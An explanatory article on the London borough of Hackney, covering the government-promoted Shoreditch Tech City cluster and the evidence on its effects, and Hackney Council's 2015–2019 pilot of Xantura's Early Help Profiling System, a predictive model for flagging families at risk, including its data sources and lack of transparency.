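# Hackney: Shoreditch's Tech City and the council's dropped Xantura child-risk algorithm

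## Hackney, its technology firms and its duties to children

Hackney is a borough of inner London, just north-east of the City of London, the capital's financial district. From November 2010 the national government promoted a cluster of startups around Shoreditch, in the south of the borough, under the name Tech City. In 2015 Hackney Council began piloting the Early Help Profiling System (EHPS), software from the company Xantura that flagged families whose children might be at risk of neglect or abuse. The council ended the pilot in 2019. Different public bodies ran the two projects, under different powers and with separate funding.

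### The borough and the cluster

The present borough dates from 1965, when a reorganisation of London's government merged Hackney with its smaller neighbours Shoreditch and Stoke Newington. Shoreditch borders the City to the south and the borough of Islington to the west. Web companies began to gather around 2008 at the Old Street roundabout, on the Islington border, so the cluster has always straddled two boroughs and neither council's statistics cover all of it. Rents were lower than in the neighbouring City. The 2008 financial crisis reduced rents further and left skilled bank staff out of work, including some who were interested in starting companies. People in the trade jokingly called the place Silicon Roundabout. The government later used the name Tech City for a longer stretch of east London, reaching as far as the Olympic Park.

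Hackney has many small firms for its size. Hackney Council's *A Profile of Hackney, its People and Place* (2024) reports 25,660 business units in March 2022, against an average of 18,049 for London boroughs, and classes 16% of the borough's businesses as digital and 28% as creative. These figures cover the whole borough and exclude firms on the Islington side of the roundabout.

Hackney covers 19 square kilometres and had an estimated 266,241 residents in mid-2025. *Hackney key facts and insights*, by OCSI, a research company that compiles local statistics, gives 266,758 for mid-2024. The small difference is not good evidence of decline, because the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has since revised its 2024 estimates. The population of London as a whole fell by 0.29% in the year to mid-2025, according to the ONS's *Population estimates for England and Wales* (2026).

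The usual measure of a borough's deprivation is the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) compiles from neighbourhood data. London Sport's *Updated Indicies of Multiple Deprivation (IMD) for England 2025* places Hackney 10th most deprived in England and third in London, behind Newham and Barking and Dagenham. But OCSI's *Deprivation in London* (2026) explains that a borough's rank can shift with the method of summarising its neighbourhoods. The average rank picks out boroughs where deprivation is uniform, while the average score gives more weight to the worst-off neighbourhoods. The effect can be large. Hackney is 22nd in one widely repeated ranking from the 2019 index, but 7th of 317 in the CQC's *Hackney Council* (2026), a profile by the regulator of health and adult social care. The CQC figure is probably also from 2019,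 when England had 317 districts. The borough's published ranks (2nd in 2010, 22nd in 2019, 10th in 2025) are therefore not reliable evidence that its relative deprivation fell and then rose.

OCSI counts 40.5% of Hackney's neighbourhoods among the most deprived fifth in England, about twice the share an even spread would give. Trust for London's *Deprivation deep dive (3)* identifies a cluster of Hackney neighbourhoods that moved out of London's most deprived fifth between 2019 and 2025.

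Hackney and neighbouring Tower Hamlets are the most deprived districts in the country for income deprivation among children, according to MHCLG's *English indices of deprivation 2025*. Hackney Council's *Self Evaluation and Annual Report 2024/25* reports that 43% of the borough's children live in poverty, the third highest rate in London, and that about 4,000 are in temporary accommodation. Ofsted's *Hackney Central*, a local profile by the inspectorate of schools and children's services, reports that 64% of children are in low-income families, compared with 38% nationally. The 43% and 64% figures use different definitions of low income, so they cannot both be cited as the child poverty rate, but each puts Hackney near the top of its comparison group.

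### Who held which powers

Tech City was a national government project, which the prime minister, David Cameron, announced in a speech in November 2010. UK Trade & Investment, then a government department, founded the Tech City Investment Organisation to promote the cluster, and Boris Johnson, as Mayor of London, gave it money. The Mayor of London heads a city-wide authority, while Hackney has its own mayor, whom the borough's voters have elected directly since 2002 to lead the council.

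The council could influence the cluster mainly through planning. It decides most applications to build or to change the use of a building, and it writes the Local Plan it judges them against. The current plan, adopted in July 2020, runs to 2033 and provides for 23,000 new jobs and up to 26,250 new homes, about 7,000 of them in and around Shoreditch. Hackney could influence how much office space and housing was built near the roundabout, but only on its own side of the border. It had no control over the national programme that was drawing attention to the area.

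Parliament sets the duties for children's social care and Ofsted inspects it, but the borough runs the service, employs the social workers and covers any overspend. It was therefore up to the council whether to try out a risk model on Hackney's families.

### From early help to care

English councils help children at several levels of seriousness. In Hackney Council's counts below, the numbers fall quickly as the levels become more serious.

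| Step | What it means | Hackney |
|---|---|---|
| Universal services | Schools, children's centres and youth clubs, open to all | About 14,291 young people used the council's youth service in 2024/25 |
| Early help | Voluntary, time-limited support before problems are serious enough for compulsory social work involvement | 2,065 early help assessments in 2024/25 |
| Child in need | A plan for a child who needs extra services to stay healthy and develop | 414 children in March 2025 |
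| Child protection plan | A plan that several agencies share for a child at risk of significant harm | 225 children in March 2025 |
| Care | The council looks after the child, often under a court order | 352 children in March 2025 |

Families move in both directions, which staff call "stepping up" and "stepping down". The important boundary for parents is between child in need and child protection, because below it support normally depends on their agreement. If social workers suspect significant harm, they must open an investigation under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, whether or not the parents agree. The investigation can lead to a conference of professionals, which decides whether the child needs a protection plan. Hackney began 1,352 section 47 investigations in 2024/25, and about a quarter led to a conference.

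Concerns about children from teachers, police officers, doctors and others go first to the multi-agency safeguarding hub (MASH), a team of council, police, health and other staff. The team pools what its agencies know about the family and decides where the case should go. Some cases need nothing further, some go to early help, and some are referred to social workers for a statutory (legally required) assessment. In 2024/25 the MASH received 14,649 contacts, about 40 a day, and a quarter of them became referrals. Social workers completed 3,387 assessments that year, and 72% of these ended with no further social work.

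The council is troubled by that last figure, because an assessment is intrusive for a family and takes up weeks of a social worker's time. Hackney Council reports that it brought the share down to 58% between April and September 2025 by sending more cases from the MASH to early help. The opposite error, missing a child in danger, is far worse. In interviews for *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018), Xantura's developers pointed to notorious cases such as those of Victoria Climbié and "Baby P", two children who died from abuse after agencies had failed to share and act on what they knew. A tool that claims to sort families better is attractive to a service that makes both kinds of error under public scrutiny.

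The council reviewed 359 children whose cases the MASH had categorised as physical abuse referrals in autumn 2024. It found that 81% were Black or "Global Majority", the council's term for people who are not white, compared with 62% of the borough's young population. The disparity seemed to begin at the point of contact, before any social worker had made a decision. It narrowed at some later stages but widened again at the end, when 12 of the 13 children whom staff sent on to a child protection conference were Black or Global Majority. That last group is very small. The review also came five years after the EHPS pilot ended, so it is not direct evidence about the software, but it matters for any model built from such records.

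Under a national reform, the Families First Partnership, councils are merging targeted early help with child in need work into a single "Family Help" service, which Hackney planned to introduce in phases from April 2026. The two were still separate during the pilot, and the EHPS was meant to find families who needed early help rather than child in need work.

### Money after 2010

From 2010 the national government cut its grants to English councils, but the councils' legal duties to children remained. Dencik and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab studied six public-sector data systems, including Hackney's, and found councils adopting them as they struggled with austerity and rising need. Hackney's accounts fit that description. Its children's service has had to draw on reserves since 2012/13, which the council attributes to more children in care and more complex cases, and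 it saved £15.0 million over twelve years. In 2024/25 it overspent its net budget of £70.6 million by £6.1 million, even after using £18.0 million of grants and reserves.

Much of the pressure comes from the last stage, when children are taken into care. A place in a residential home costs Hackney about £370,000 a year on average. The number of children in care fell from 405 in March 2022 to 352 in March 2025, so numbers alone cannot explain the recent strain. The council also blames the complexity of children's needs and the price of placements.

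At such prices, even a little successful prevention looks like good value. London Councils' *Venture Spotlight*, a promotional page for the EHPS, projected more than £700,000 in "cost avoidance" for each borough from identifying families sooner. That is roughly the cost of two residential places for a year at Hackney's recent prices, so the claim sounds modest, but it would be hard to confirm. A council would have to show that particular children would have needed more expensive help if nobody had flagged their families, which is much harder than counting alerts.

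The Troubled Families programme, which began in April 2012 and later became Supporting Families, gave councils another financial reason to look for families in their data. It paid councils for work with families who had several problems at once, such as unemployment, truancy, poor health, crime and domestic abuse. Each family was to have one assessment, one plan and one lead worker. Because the money was tied to families who met the criteria, councils had to find them first, and the evidence of their problems was spread across schools, police, housing and benefits offices. Dencik and colleagues describe how Manchester City Council bought data-matching software in 2012 partly for this purpose. The London borough of Camden used its own record-matching system to meet the programme's requirements. London Councils listed "increased identification of Troubled Families" among the benefits of the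 EHPS, along with savings of about £120,000 in the teams that ran the programme.

The programme closed on 31 March 2025. The Department for Education's *Supporting Families* (2025) credits it with 858,179 successful family outcomes over 13 years. This counts families who met the programme's standard of success, some of whom would presumably have improved without it.

Hackney shared the cost of the EHPS with an innovation programme called London Ventures. London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, ran the programme with the professional services firm EY. The programme introduced technology suppliers to boroughs and supported the development of the suppliers' products. London Councils both backed and promoted the EHPS, which is a reason to treat its figures with care.

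### Risk models and coded records

A predictive risk model uses past records to estimate how likely a person or family is to experience a given bad outcome. Analysts start with old cases in which the outcome is known, measure which facts, such as school exclusions or rent arrears, tended to precede it, and apply the resulting weights to families whose outcome is not yet known. Staff then choose a threshold, and the system sends an alert about any family whose estimated risk passes it. Because the model reproduces patterns in the records, it may overestimate the risk for groups that come to the authorities' notice more readily than others with similar problems.

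Precision is the share of a model's flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of all true cases that it flags. High precision is hard to achieve when the outcome is rare. Hackney has about 54,000 children, of whom 225 were on protection plans in March 2025. Suppose a model flagged 150 of those 225 and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, or about 1,075 children. Its recall would be 150/225, or 67%, but its precision would be 150/1,225, or about 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts would be wrong. These error rates are invented, and the EHPS had an easier task because it sought a wider group, families who might benefit from early help. Still, a claim that a model finds most children at risk is incomplete without the number of other children it flags.

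Pseudonymised data are records in which codes replace names and other identifiers. The codes let an analyst see that a school record and a housing record belong to the same person without learning who that person is. Unlike with anonymous data, whoever holds the key can turn the codes back into names. A warning system for families needs this step because a social worker cannot use an alert without a name.

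### Timeline, 2008 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Web companies gather around the Old Street roundabout, soon nicknamed Silicon Roundabout |
| November 2010 | David Cameron announces Tech City |
| March 2012 | Google opens Campus London, a building for startups, near the roundabout |
| April 2012 | The Troubled Families programme begins |
| 2015 | Hackney Council starts to pilot the EHPS |
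| September 2018 | *The Guardian* reports on councils' use of personal data to predict child abuse |
| December 2018 | Dencik and colleagues publish their case study of the EHPS |
| 2019 | Hackney Council ends the pilot |
| July 2020 | Hackney Council adopts its Local Plan to 2033 |
| September 2021 | Hackney Council sets up an Early Help Hub within the MASH |
| March 2025 | Supporting Families, formerly Troubled Families, closes |
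| April 2026 | Planned start of Hackney's merged Family Help service |

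## Tech City: how government promoted the Shoreditch cluster and what it achieved

### Before the programme

Technology firms had been gathering in Shoreditch for more than a decade before ministers took an interest. *Here be startups* (Nathan and Vandore, 2014) dates the cluster from the 1990s. Many of its firms came out of advertising, design and publishing. Creative workers had moved east from Soho because studios in Clerkenwell and Shoreditch were cheaper, according to *Cameron's 'tech city' vision is laudable, but more needs to be done* (Carroll). Open-source software and home broadband then made a web business cheap to start, which mattered because British startups struggled to raise money.

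Max Nathan, an urban economist at University College London (UCL), measured the mix of firms in *Does Light Touch Cluster Policy Work?* (2019), the main study of the programme. He separates "digital content" firms, such as advertising, media and design companies, from "digital technology" firms, which mainly make hardware and software. Between 1997 and 2010, an average neighbourhood near the roundabout had about 57 content sites and 16 technology sites, compared with nine and four elsewhere in London.

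The cheap offices and laid-off bankers of 2008 added to a cluster that already existed. The press also noticed the cluster that year. Matt Biddulph of Dopplr, a startup for sharing travel plans, coined the name Silicon Roundabout, and WIRED magazine began mapping the area's digital businesses in October 2009.

Government had played little part in the Shoreditch cluster's growth. Neither a national survey of clusters in 2001 nor a growth strategy for the City's fringe in 2003 mentions it. Browne (2010), in *East London Tech City*, a post on City Hall's data website six weeks after the prime minister's announcement, conceded that Shoreditch had succeeded "largely without any state investment" and asked readers what kind of support government should provide.

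### The speech of 4 November 2010

Sources disagree about where David Cameron spoke. A government notice, *A blueprint for technology*, places the event in Shoreditch. *Transcript*, WIRED's report from the day (Geere, 2010), and the magazine's later feature *Silicon comes to Stratford* both place it at the Old Truman Brewery on Brick Lane. The brewery is more likely, because "Shoreditch" is a loose name for the whole district. The brewery is in Tower Hamlets, a short walk outside Hackney.

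*East End Tech City speech* (Cameron, 2010), an official transcript, sets out an ambition to make east London one of the world's great technology centres and a challenger to Silicon Valley. Cameron argued that earlier governments had failed because they tried to design clusters from above. Silicon Valley had grown largely by itself, he said, so ministers should "go with the grain of what is already there". As evidence for choosing the area, he cited its growth from 15 technology startups to more than 100 in three years. The Olympic Park, a few Tube stops away, offered nearly one million square feet for startups to expand into.

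Most of the public money announced in the speech was for the whole country. It included £200 million of equity finance for growing businesses and £200 million for new Technology and Innovation Centres, one of which might go to the Olympic Park. UK Trade & Investment would spend at least £15 million on technology companies and establish a presence in east London. Cameron also promised a review of intellectual property law and a visa for entrepreneurs with serious financial backing.

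The local part of the plan consisted mainly of pledges by companies and universities:

| Kind of help | Pledges |
|---|---|
| Olympic Park | The park's legacy company would create "accelerator" offices for young firms. Cisco would open an innovation centre. UCL and Loughborough University would build links with business, and Imperial Innovations would advise. |
| Advice | McKinsey would help startups grow, and Qualcomm would advise them on intellectual property. |
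| Broadband | BT would bring forward superfast connections. |
| Finance | Vodafone would bring its investment fund to London. Silicon Valley Bank would become a full UK bank, and Barclays would open a specialist service in east London. |
| Research and events | Intel would open a laboratory and Google an "Innovation Hub". Facebook would give its events for developers a permanent home. |

The speech gave no sums or deadlines for these pledges, and some had little to do with Shoreditch. A UK licence for Silicon Valley Bank, for example, would help firms anywhere in the country. Carroll objected that the plan had no concrete measures on startup funding and gave universities no role. That was too harsh, given the equity finance and the roles of three universities in the Olympic Park plan, though none of those roles was in Shoreditch itself.

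The link with the Olympic Park failed first. Nathan reports that policymakers dropped it as unfeasible within a year, although in November 2011 Hackney Gazette's *PM David Cameron visits Shoreditch tech hub The Trampery* still described Tech City as reaching the Olympic Stadium. The park developed separately. Its press and broadcast centres, at Hackney Wick on the borough's eastern edge, became Here East, a business campus where UCL and Loughborough have space.

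### The organisations and what became of them

The Tech City Investment Organisation was meant to be a single point of contact for startups, investors and foreign companies. It marketed the area, introduced firms to one another and to officials, and ran support schemes for selected companies, typically 50 or fewer at a time. UK Trade & Investment also held monthly clinics where founders could question government specialists. The entrepreneur Eric van der Kleij was the organisation's first head. In October 2012, the government hired Joanna Shields, a former Facebook executive, to lead it, according to International Business Times' *Tech City Creator and Downing Street Advisor Rohan Silva Resigns*.

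The programme was cheap. SQW's government-commissioned *Tech City UK Impact Evaluation* (2017) puts core public funding at about £2 million a year. Tax breaks for investors in young companies cost more, but they applied nationwide.

Promoting the cluster to foreign investors had little visible effect on its make-up. In Nathan's data, foreign-owned firms accounted for 21% of the technology sites that appeared in the cluster between 2009 and 2010, and 18% between 2013 and 2014. The share for 2016–17 is only 4%, but that figure is unreliable. The number of foreign-owned technology sites in the whole UK drops from 53,647 to 14,309 in the same data, which looks more like a change in the records than firms leaving.

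Google's pledge led to the best-known building, Campus London. The company took over seven storeys on Bonhill Street in 2011 and opened them in March 2012, offering startups workspace, talks and training. Crandall describes it in *London's Tech City* as Google's first physical startup hub anywhere. Campus London was still running a residency for young companies in 2018.

The investment organisation gradually shifted its focus away from Shoreditch. In late 2014 it became Tech City UK and turned to cities across the country, and in spring 2018 it became Tech Nation. Frontier Economics' *An evaluation of DSIT grant funding for Tech Nation* estimates that its growth programmes generated about £44 million between 2020/21 and 2022/23, more than the government's total funding for the organisation in that period. Half of the participants in the final year were still in London. The estimate covers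 a national support scheme, so it does not show whether the original programme helped Shoreditch. In 2023 the government gave the next grant to Eagle Labs, a startup programme run by Barclays, and Tech Nation closed. Founders Forum, a private network for entrepreneurs, bought the name and relaunched it later that year.

### Why the firm counts do not measure growth

Supporters of the programme often cited the rising number of firms. The published counts cannot bear that weight:

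| Date | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 or 2008 | 15 | Startups around Old Street and Shoreditch, as Cameron and later press reports counted them |
| 2010 | 85 | Startups in the area |
| November 2010 | More than 100 | "High-tech companies", in Cameron's speech |
| November 2010 | 200 | Baseline for the official Tech City Map, in the Hackney Gazette |
| 2011 | About 200 | Firms in the area |
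| November 2011 | 600 | The Tech City Map |
| 2012 | 5,000 | Technology companies in a wider area around the roundabout, in WIRED |
| 2013 | More than 1,300 | International Business Times and Crandall |

These figures differ because their compilers counted differently, so they don't show that the cluster grew sixtyfold in two years and then lost three-quarters of its firms. The early lists covered startups that their compilers knew about, while the 5,000 figure counted any technology company in a larger area. Tech City never had an official boundary, so each compiler could choose one. When Cameron unveiled the Tech City Map, the Hackney Gazette reported that the number of firms had trebled in a year. Trampoline Systems, a firm in the cluster, had built the map, and a fuller search would have raised the total even if no new company had opened.

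Nathan counts about 2,800 technology firms at the launch, some 28 times Cameron's figure. The count covers the area within one kilometre of the roundabout and uses official industry codes, which class book publishers, photographers and cinemas as digital content businesses. This definition is broad but stays the same from year to year. Nathan's figures for firms that stayed and firms that arrived add up to 2,843 sites in 2010, 3,265 in 2014 and 5,598 in 2017, so on this measure the cluster roughly doubled in seven years. Much of the increase came in the last year, when the total rose by about a third, and part of that jump may again come from changes in the records.

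### Did the programme cause the growth?

The Shoreditch cluster was already growing and would probably have kept growing without Tech City. Nathan tried to separate the programme's effect from that trend in a working paper, which the journal *Research Policy* published in 2022. The figures here come from the 2019 version.

The data come from the Business Structure Database, which covers over 99% of UK economic activity and gives each site's postcode, industry, employment and revenue. Nathan grouped the sites into small census neighbourhoods for each year from 1997 to 2017. Twenty-five of these neighbourhoods lie within a kilometre of the roundabout. For comparison, Nathan chose 213 other technology hotspots in London, all at least a kilometre from the cluster's edge.

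None of the hotspots resembles Shoreditch closely, so Nathan used a method called synthetic control. It builds an artificial Shoreditch from a weighted average of the comparison neighbourhoods. The weights, which add up to one, make this average match the real cluster as closely as possible before 2011, both in technology firms and in features such as cafes, stations and the share of young residents. If Y is the outcome in the real cluster in a given year, Yⱼ the outcome in comparison neighbourhood j, and wⱼ its weight, then:

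estimated effect = Y − Σ wⱼYⱼ

The artificial Shoreditch estimates what would have happened without the programme. To check whether a gap between the real and artificial Shoreditch could be due to chance, Nathan repeated the exercise for each comparison neighbourhood as if it had been the target. The gap counts as significant only if few of these neighbourhoods show one as large, after allowing for how closely each matched its own artificial version before the programme.

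| Outcome after the launch | Digital technology | Digital content |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | +27% | +7.9% |
| Number of jobs | +44% | +12.3% (marginal) |
| Share of all local sites | +1.3 points | +2 points (marginal) |
| Share of all local jobs | +3.1 points | +4.9 points |
| Revenue per worker | −4.3% (marginal) | +13.9% |

Technology firms became more numerous and more tightly packed, but the percentages start from a low base, and the 27% amounts to about 108 extra sites. The paper's totals for content firms are less reliable. It gives 367 extra sites in one place and 382 in another, while 7.9% of its pre-programme average is about 112.

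The productivity findings are weaker than the table suggests. Nathan reran the analysis in eight other ways, and the effect on revenue per worker was not significant in any of them. Revenue per worker is also a rough measure of productivity, because it falls when competitors take a firm's customers, even if the firm's staff work as well as before.

The split between content and technology firms makes sense. Firms in a cluster benefit from sharing workers, contacts and ideas, but they also bid up one another's rents and compete for the same business. Established content firms had the networks to profit from a bigger cluster. The newer technology firms crowded together within 250 metres of the roundabout, while content firms shifted towards the edges. Nathan found no increase in the number of firms growing rapidly, which the business support was supposed to encourage.

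The timing is the most serious problem for the programme's supporters. Nathan reran the analysis with a false start date of 2008, when the press discovered Silicon Roundabout, and found significant "effects" in seven of ten outcomes before the programme existed. The estimate for digital technology sites was 11.6% a year in 2008–10, against 3.9% a year in 2011–17. For content sites, it was 6.3% against 1.1%.

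These yearly rates are average gaps divided by the number of years, so a single lasting jump would look 2.3 times as large over three years as over seven. The rates for both kinds of site differ by more than that, so the conclusion holds for the number of firms. It is less secure for digital technology jobs, where the rates are 9.5% and 6.3%. The 27% in the table probably includes a good deal of growth that was already under way, and much of the effect the government later paid for seems to have come from a joke name and some free press coverage.

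### Rents, displacement and who gained

An early criticism of the programme came in 2012, when the think tank Centre for London published *A Tale of Tech City*, the first independent study of the cluster and the government's approach. It warned that the effort lacked focus and could be counterproductive, and pointed to shortages of skills and mentors, poor connectivity and rising costs. Overman (2012), in *Cluster Policy and (a tale of) Tech City*, read its recommendations as implying that policy was going wrong. Nathan worked on both the report and the later evaluation, so their criticisms are not wholly independent.

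James Dyson, the vacuum-cleaner manufacturer, complained the same year that public money would attract international companies, pushing up rents without helping startups. He thought hardware firms, like his own, had more potential than internet ones. He was right at least about the direction of rents. Nathan shows that prime rents in Clerkenwell and Shoreditch rose between 2008 and 2014, including relative to similar parts of central London. *The nested structure of urban business clusters* (2019) attributes the departure of small local firms partly to the publicity and to investment by Google, Cisco and Vodafone.

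In Nathan's data, 158 technology sites moved from the cluster to elsewhere in London between 2009 and 2010, or 5.6% of those present at the start. Between 2016 and 2017, 310 sites (7.3%) did so, but 488 moved in from the rest of London, and a smaller share of firms closed than before. Firms were displaced, but the cluster was gaining more than it lost. The data leave out most businesses with no employees and less than £75,000 in revenue, which a rent rise would hurt first.

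Nathan partly defended the policy in a December 2019 LSE Business Review post. He argued that Tech City showed government could influence a cluster without spending huge sums, and that clearer objectives might have produced a better balance of gains and losses. He also cautioned that light-touch methods are less likely to work where no cluster exists yet. Other defenders point to London's successful companies and to venture capital investment, which rose from £384 million in 2013 to £1.8 billion in 2018. But the investment figures cover the whole city, and some of the successes, such as Last.fm, came before the programme.

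There is much less evidence about the people who already lived nearby. Newcomers were displacing some of them well before 2010. In UKTN's *Tech City is five* (2015), Charles Armstrong, founder of the Shoreditch workspace The Trampery, recalls that he and a designer moved into a council block at Arnold Circus in 2001 as its first non-Bangladeshi tenants in a generation. Nathan's job figures do not show who took the new posts. Centre for London later reported that digital employers were short of skilled workers and examined training as a way to connect local people with those employers. One attempt at this, Tech City College in neighbouring Islington, opened in 2015 and closed in 2019 as enrolment fell.

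Hackney Council's main tool was planning. In May 2013 the government allowed owners in England to turn offices into homes without full planning permission. Homes in inner London often sell for more than offices, so the change put cheap workspace at risk, but ministers exempted Tech City and much of central London until May 2019. Hackney then kept control through an Article 4 direction, an order that withdraws this automatic permission in a named area. Owners can still apply to convert a building, but the council judges each case against its Local Plan. These limits preserve office space but don't make it affordable, since large companies can rent protected offices as easily as startups can.

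### The cluster in the 2020s

By 2021 the roundabout had lost some of its appeal. Financial News' *London's Silicon Roundabout is over* (2021) described companies that no longer felt they had to be there, because they had grown large enough for people to come to them. The Executive Brief's *UK tech's next test is beyond Silicon Roundabout*, a summary of a CNBC report written 15 years after the first wave of publicity, also treats the roundabout as an earlier phase of London technology. Both are impressions of the business mood, and a count of firms, like Nathan's, would be better evidence of decline.

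Artificial intelligence has given London's technology industry a second centre at King's Cross, in the borough of Camden, more than 2.5 kilometres west of Old Street roundabout. Google DeepMind, the city's best-known AI company, is there. Shoreditch also has AI firms, including Faculty, which builds systems for government and business and has had its headquarters on Old Street.

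## How the Early Help Profiling System worked and what families were told

Xantura is a private data analytics company that sells software to councils. It built the EHPS on Fusion, a general product it also offered for adult social care, homelessness and community safety. EY ran the London Ventures programme with London Councils and marketed the software with Xantura under the joint name EYXantura, so it had a commercial interest in a product that the programme was recommending to boroughs. *Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics* (Gillies, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the London borough of Barking and Dagenham took on a Xantura system through London Ventures without a competitive tender.

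Hamza Yusuf, then Hackney's head of finance, explained the council's thinking in a 2015 article that Dencik and colleagues quote. Research had linked child maltreatment to factors such as benefit receipt, past offending, poor school attendance and parenting difficulties. The model would find families with several of these at once, so that staff could help before the case needed compulsory social work.

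Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* quotes Steve Liddicott, a senior manager in the council's children's services, as saying that keeping even a few children out of care would save a good deal, because each cost "50-odd thousand pounds" a year, depending on the placement. His figure is far below the £370,000 Hackney now pays for a place in a residential home, presumably because most children in care live with foster families. Xantura's chief executive, Wajid Shafiq, accepted that keeping children out of care would ultimately depend on the quality of the help they received.

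### One family's data, step by step

Suppose a Hackney school has excluded a boy several times. The education service has a record of the exclusions, the youth offending team has a record of a recent offence, and children's social care has an old referral about his sister, but nobody has combined the three records.

The council supplied Xantura with extracts from systems like these. Liddicott told Community Care, a magazine for social workers, that the data went to the company anonymously. "Pseudonymised" would be more accurate, because the council later needed the names back. A Xantura developer described two stores of data to Dencik and colleagues. One held names and addresses over time, so that the software could follow changes in a household, and the other held the sensitive facts under codes. Matching linked the boy's records to one another and to those of his family. EY and Xantura's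 *Building capacity through data and analytics to improve life outcomes*, a set of marketing slides, shows identifiable and coded data on the same platform, with a step for turning codes back into names. Neither the developer's account nor the slides explain who held the key to the codes.

The risk model ran only after certain events, such as a new contact with the MASH, under rules that Xantura agreed with its clients. In the developer's example, a boy sent home from school for half a day for misbehaving would not meet the criteria. The model would run if his exclusions were becoming more frequent, he had punched a teacher, and he had recently been involved in offending or antisocial behaviour. It would not run for a child whose troubles had left no such trace in the records, however great the danger at home.

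The model then estimated the family's risk from patterns in local cases. Stephenson (2018) reports in *Early Help Profiling System* that Shu Fei Wong, who managed London Ventures projects at EY, described the predicted outcome as statutory intervention within the next six to nine months. London Councils' promotional page instead describes the system as identifying children at risk of neglect or abuse, which is a different outcome. Intervention is a decision by the authorities, so a model that predicts it learns which families social workers have stepped in to help. It would repeat any errors in those choices and count undiscovered abuse as a good outcome.

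If the estimate passed the threshold, the software restored the family's identity and sent an alert. Staff could receive it as an email linking to a secure website, or through the same channel as referrals from schools and the police. A text-generation tool, which Xantura spent 18 months building, used the data to write a report that came with the alert. The report listed the household's members, the children's school attendance, past events and earlier help, and gave the reasons for concern.

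Shafiq said the company had left out scores and traffic-light ratings because staff tend to treat them as instructions. But London Councils describes alerts that send "escalated risk scores" to social workers, and the Hackney Citizen reports that the original design gave each family a score. The design probably changed during the pilot. Removing the scores made less difference than Shafiq implied, because a social worker who received a report already knew that the family had passed the threshold.

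The social worker then decided whether to offer support. Liddicott said this would not necessarily mean a visit. The council might instead tell an agency that was already helping about the family's other problems. A developer gave the example of an education officer supporting a struggling pupil without knowing that the mother has just lost her job.

The alerts covered very few families in a borough with about 54,000 children. By March 2018, after two years of testing, the council was starting to use the software to produce a monthly list of 10 to 20 families. A monthly list is odd for a model that runs after individual events, but perhaps staff received each month's most serious alerts together. At that stage the council had used the system only for people already in contact with statutory agencies. Liddicott expected later versions to find families with no such contact, and the council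 also planned a pilot to help family doctors make referrals.

### Which records the system used

Published lists of the data often mix Hackney's records with those of other councils and with sales material. The best evidence for Hackney is Liddicott's interview and the council's answers to FOI requests from the local Liberal Democrats. Much of Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) is based on those answers. The Guardian's *Councils use 377,000 people’s data in efforts to predict child abuse* (2018) describes a contract listing the data that one unnamed council was considering, and adds that final models left some of the data out. Apolitical, a policy network, describes the model as it was on trial in several councils.

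| Evidence | Records |
|---|---|
| Reported for Hackney in 2019 | Social care referrals, safeguarding and early help interventions, school exclusions, truancy, youth offending, domestic abuse, antisocial behaviour, benefits |
| Also named by Liddicott | Housing, debt, worklessness |
| Reportedly not supplied in Hackney | Race, religion, citizenship, council tax band |
| In the contract seen by The Guardian | Housing association repairs and rent arrears, police records |
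| In general accounts of the product | Health records (Apolitical), noise complaints (Stephenson) |

It is less clear whether the EHPS used records of substance misuse. Dencik and colleagues include them in a list drawn partly from Hackney's privacy notice for the Troubled Families programme, which may have covered more than the EHPS. They also cite a London Ventures summary that mentions data gathered through "mobile phone and web technology", but found no explanation of what this meant.

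Neither the council nor Xantura published the type of model, the weight of each factor, the threshold or the full set of triggering rules. Press reports called the system artificial intelligence, a label that covers many techniques. Liddicott said that the priority of one risk depended on whether others were present. This suggests that rent arrears might count for more in a home with a record of domestic abuse, whereas in the simplest kind of model they would add the same amount to every family's score. Several statistical methods can do this, so his description does not identify the model. Without the weights, nobody outside the project could tell how much a family's poverty contributed to an alert.

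### What the council told families and the public

The council did not tell people that it was using their data in this way. In a 2015 reply to an FOI request, it said that telling them could prejudice the process. The council did not consult the public, and its privacy impact assessment recorded that families could not opt out. The privacy notice for the Troubled Families programme said that Xantura's data were encrypted and that only employees who already used similar data could see what the company supplied. Developers said that the software logged every access. These safeguards protected the data from misuse, but they did not help parents find out about an alert or correct a mistake in it.

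The council's reason for secrecy would be stronger if the EHPS had been used to investigate crimes. Early help is voluntary, so staff had to approach a family openly before providing it. Telling residents that the system existed would also not have revealed which families were on that month's list. Officials who ran Manchester's data-matching system said they asked for consent as good practice, though they sometimes shared data without it.

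The council also withheld information from researchers. Aleksi Knuutila asked for documents about the system, and in April 2018 the council refused to release the operating manuals and data-sharing agreements. It relied on section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects commercial interests unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. The council argued that Xantura expected to sell the product and that details of a pilot were of limited public use. Child Protection Resource's *Garbage In* quotes a similar refusal to release the financial terms. When Dencik and colleagues asked about several of Hackney's data systems at once, the council replied that answering would take more hours than the law required.

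In October 2018 the council also refused to tell the Hackney Citizen which indicators the model used, again at Xantura's request. The company dropped this objection that December. The council's later answers named types of records without revealing the formula, which suggests that it could have released the list much earlier. When Gillies and colleagues asked councils across Britain about their data systems, Hackney again cited commercial confidentiality, this time to withhold evaluation reports.

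Other governments have published more about their models. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes how New Zealand's government released details of a proposed model for predicting child abuse, which academics examined and criticised before the government abandoned the plan. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania made the workings of its child-protection algorithm public and still used it. A council can therefore open a model to scrutiny without making it useless, although Xantura had a commercial reason for secrecy that a government building its own model would not.

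### The Guardian's investigation and the objections

The pilot became a national story in September 2018, when the Guardian reported that at least five councils had developed or introduced systems to predict which children needed protection. Hackney had hired Xantura, as had Thurrock, a council east of London. Newham and Bristol had built their own systems, and Brent was working on one to predict which young people might be exploited by gangs. The figure of 377,000 people in the Guardian's headline is a total for the different systems, so it does not show how many Hackney residents had their data processed.

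Hackney told the newspaper that its system had produced 350 alerts. The monthly lists of 20 families began around March and could account for only about 140 of these, so most probably came from the testing period.

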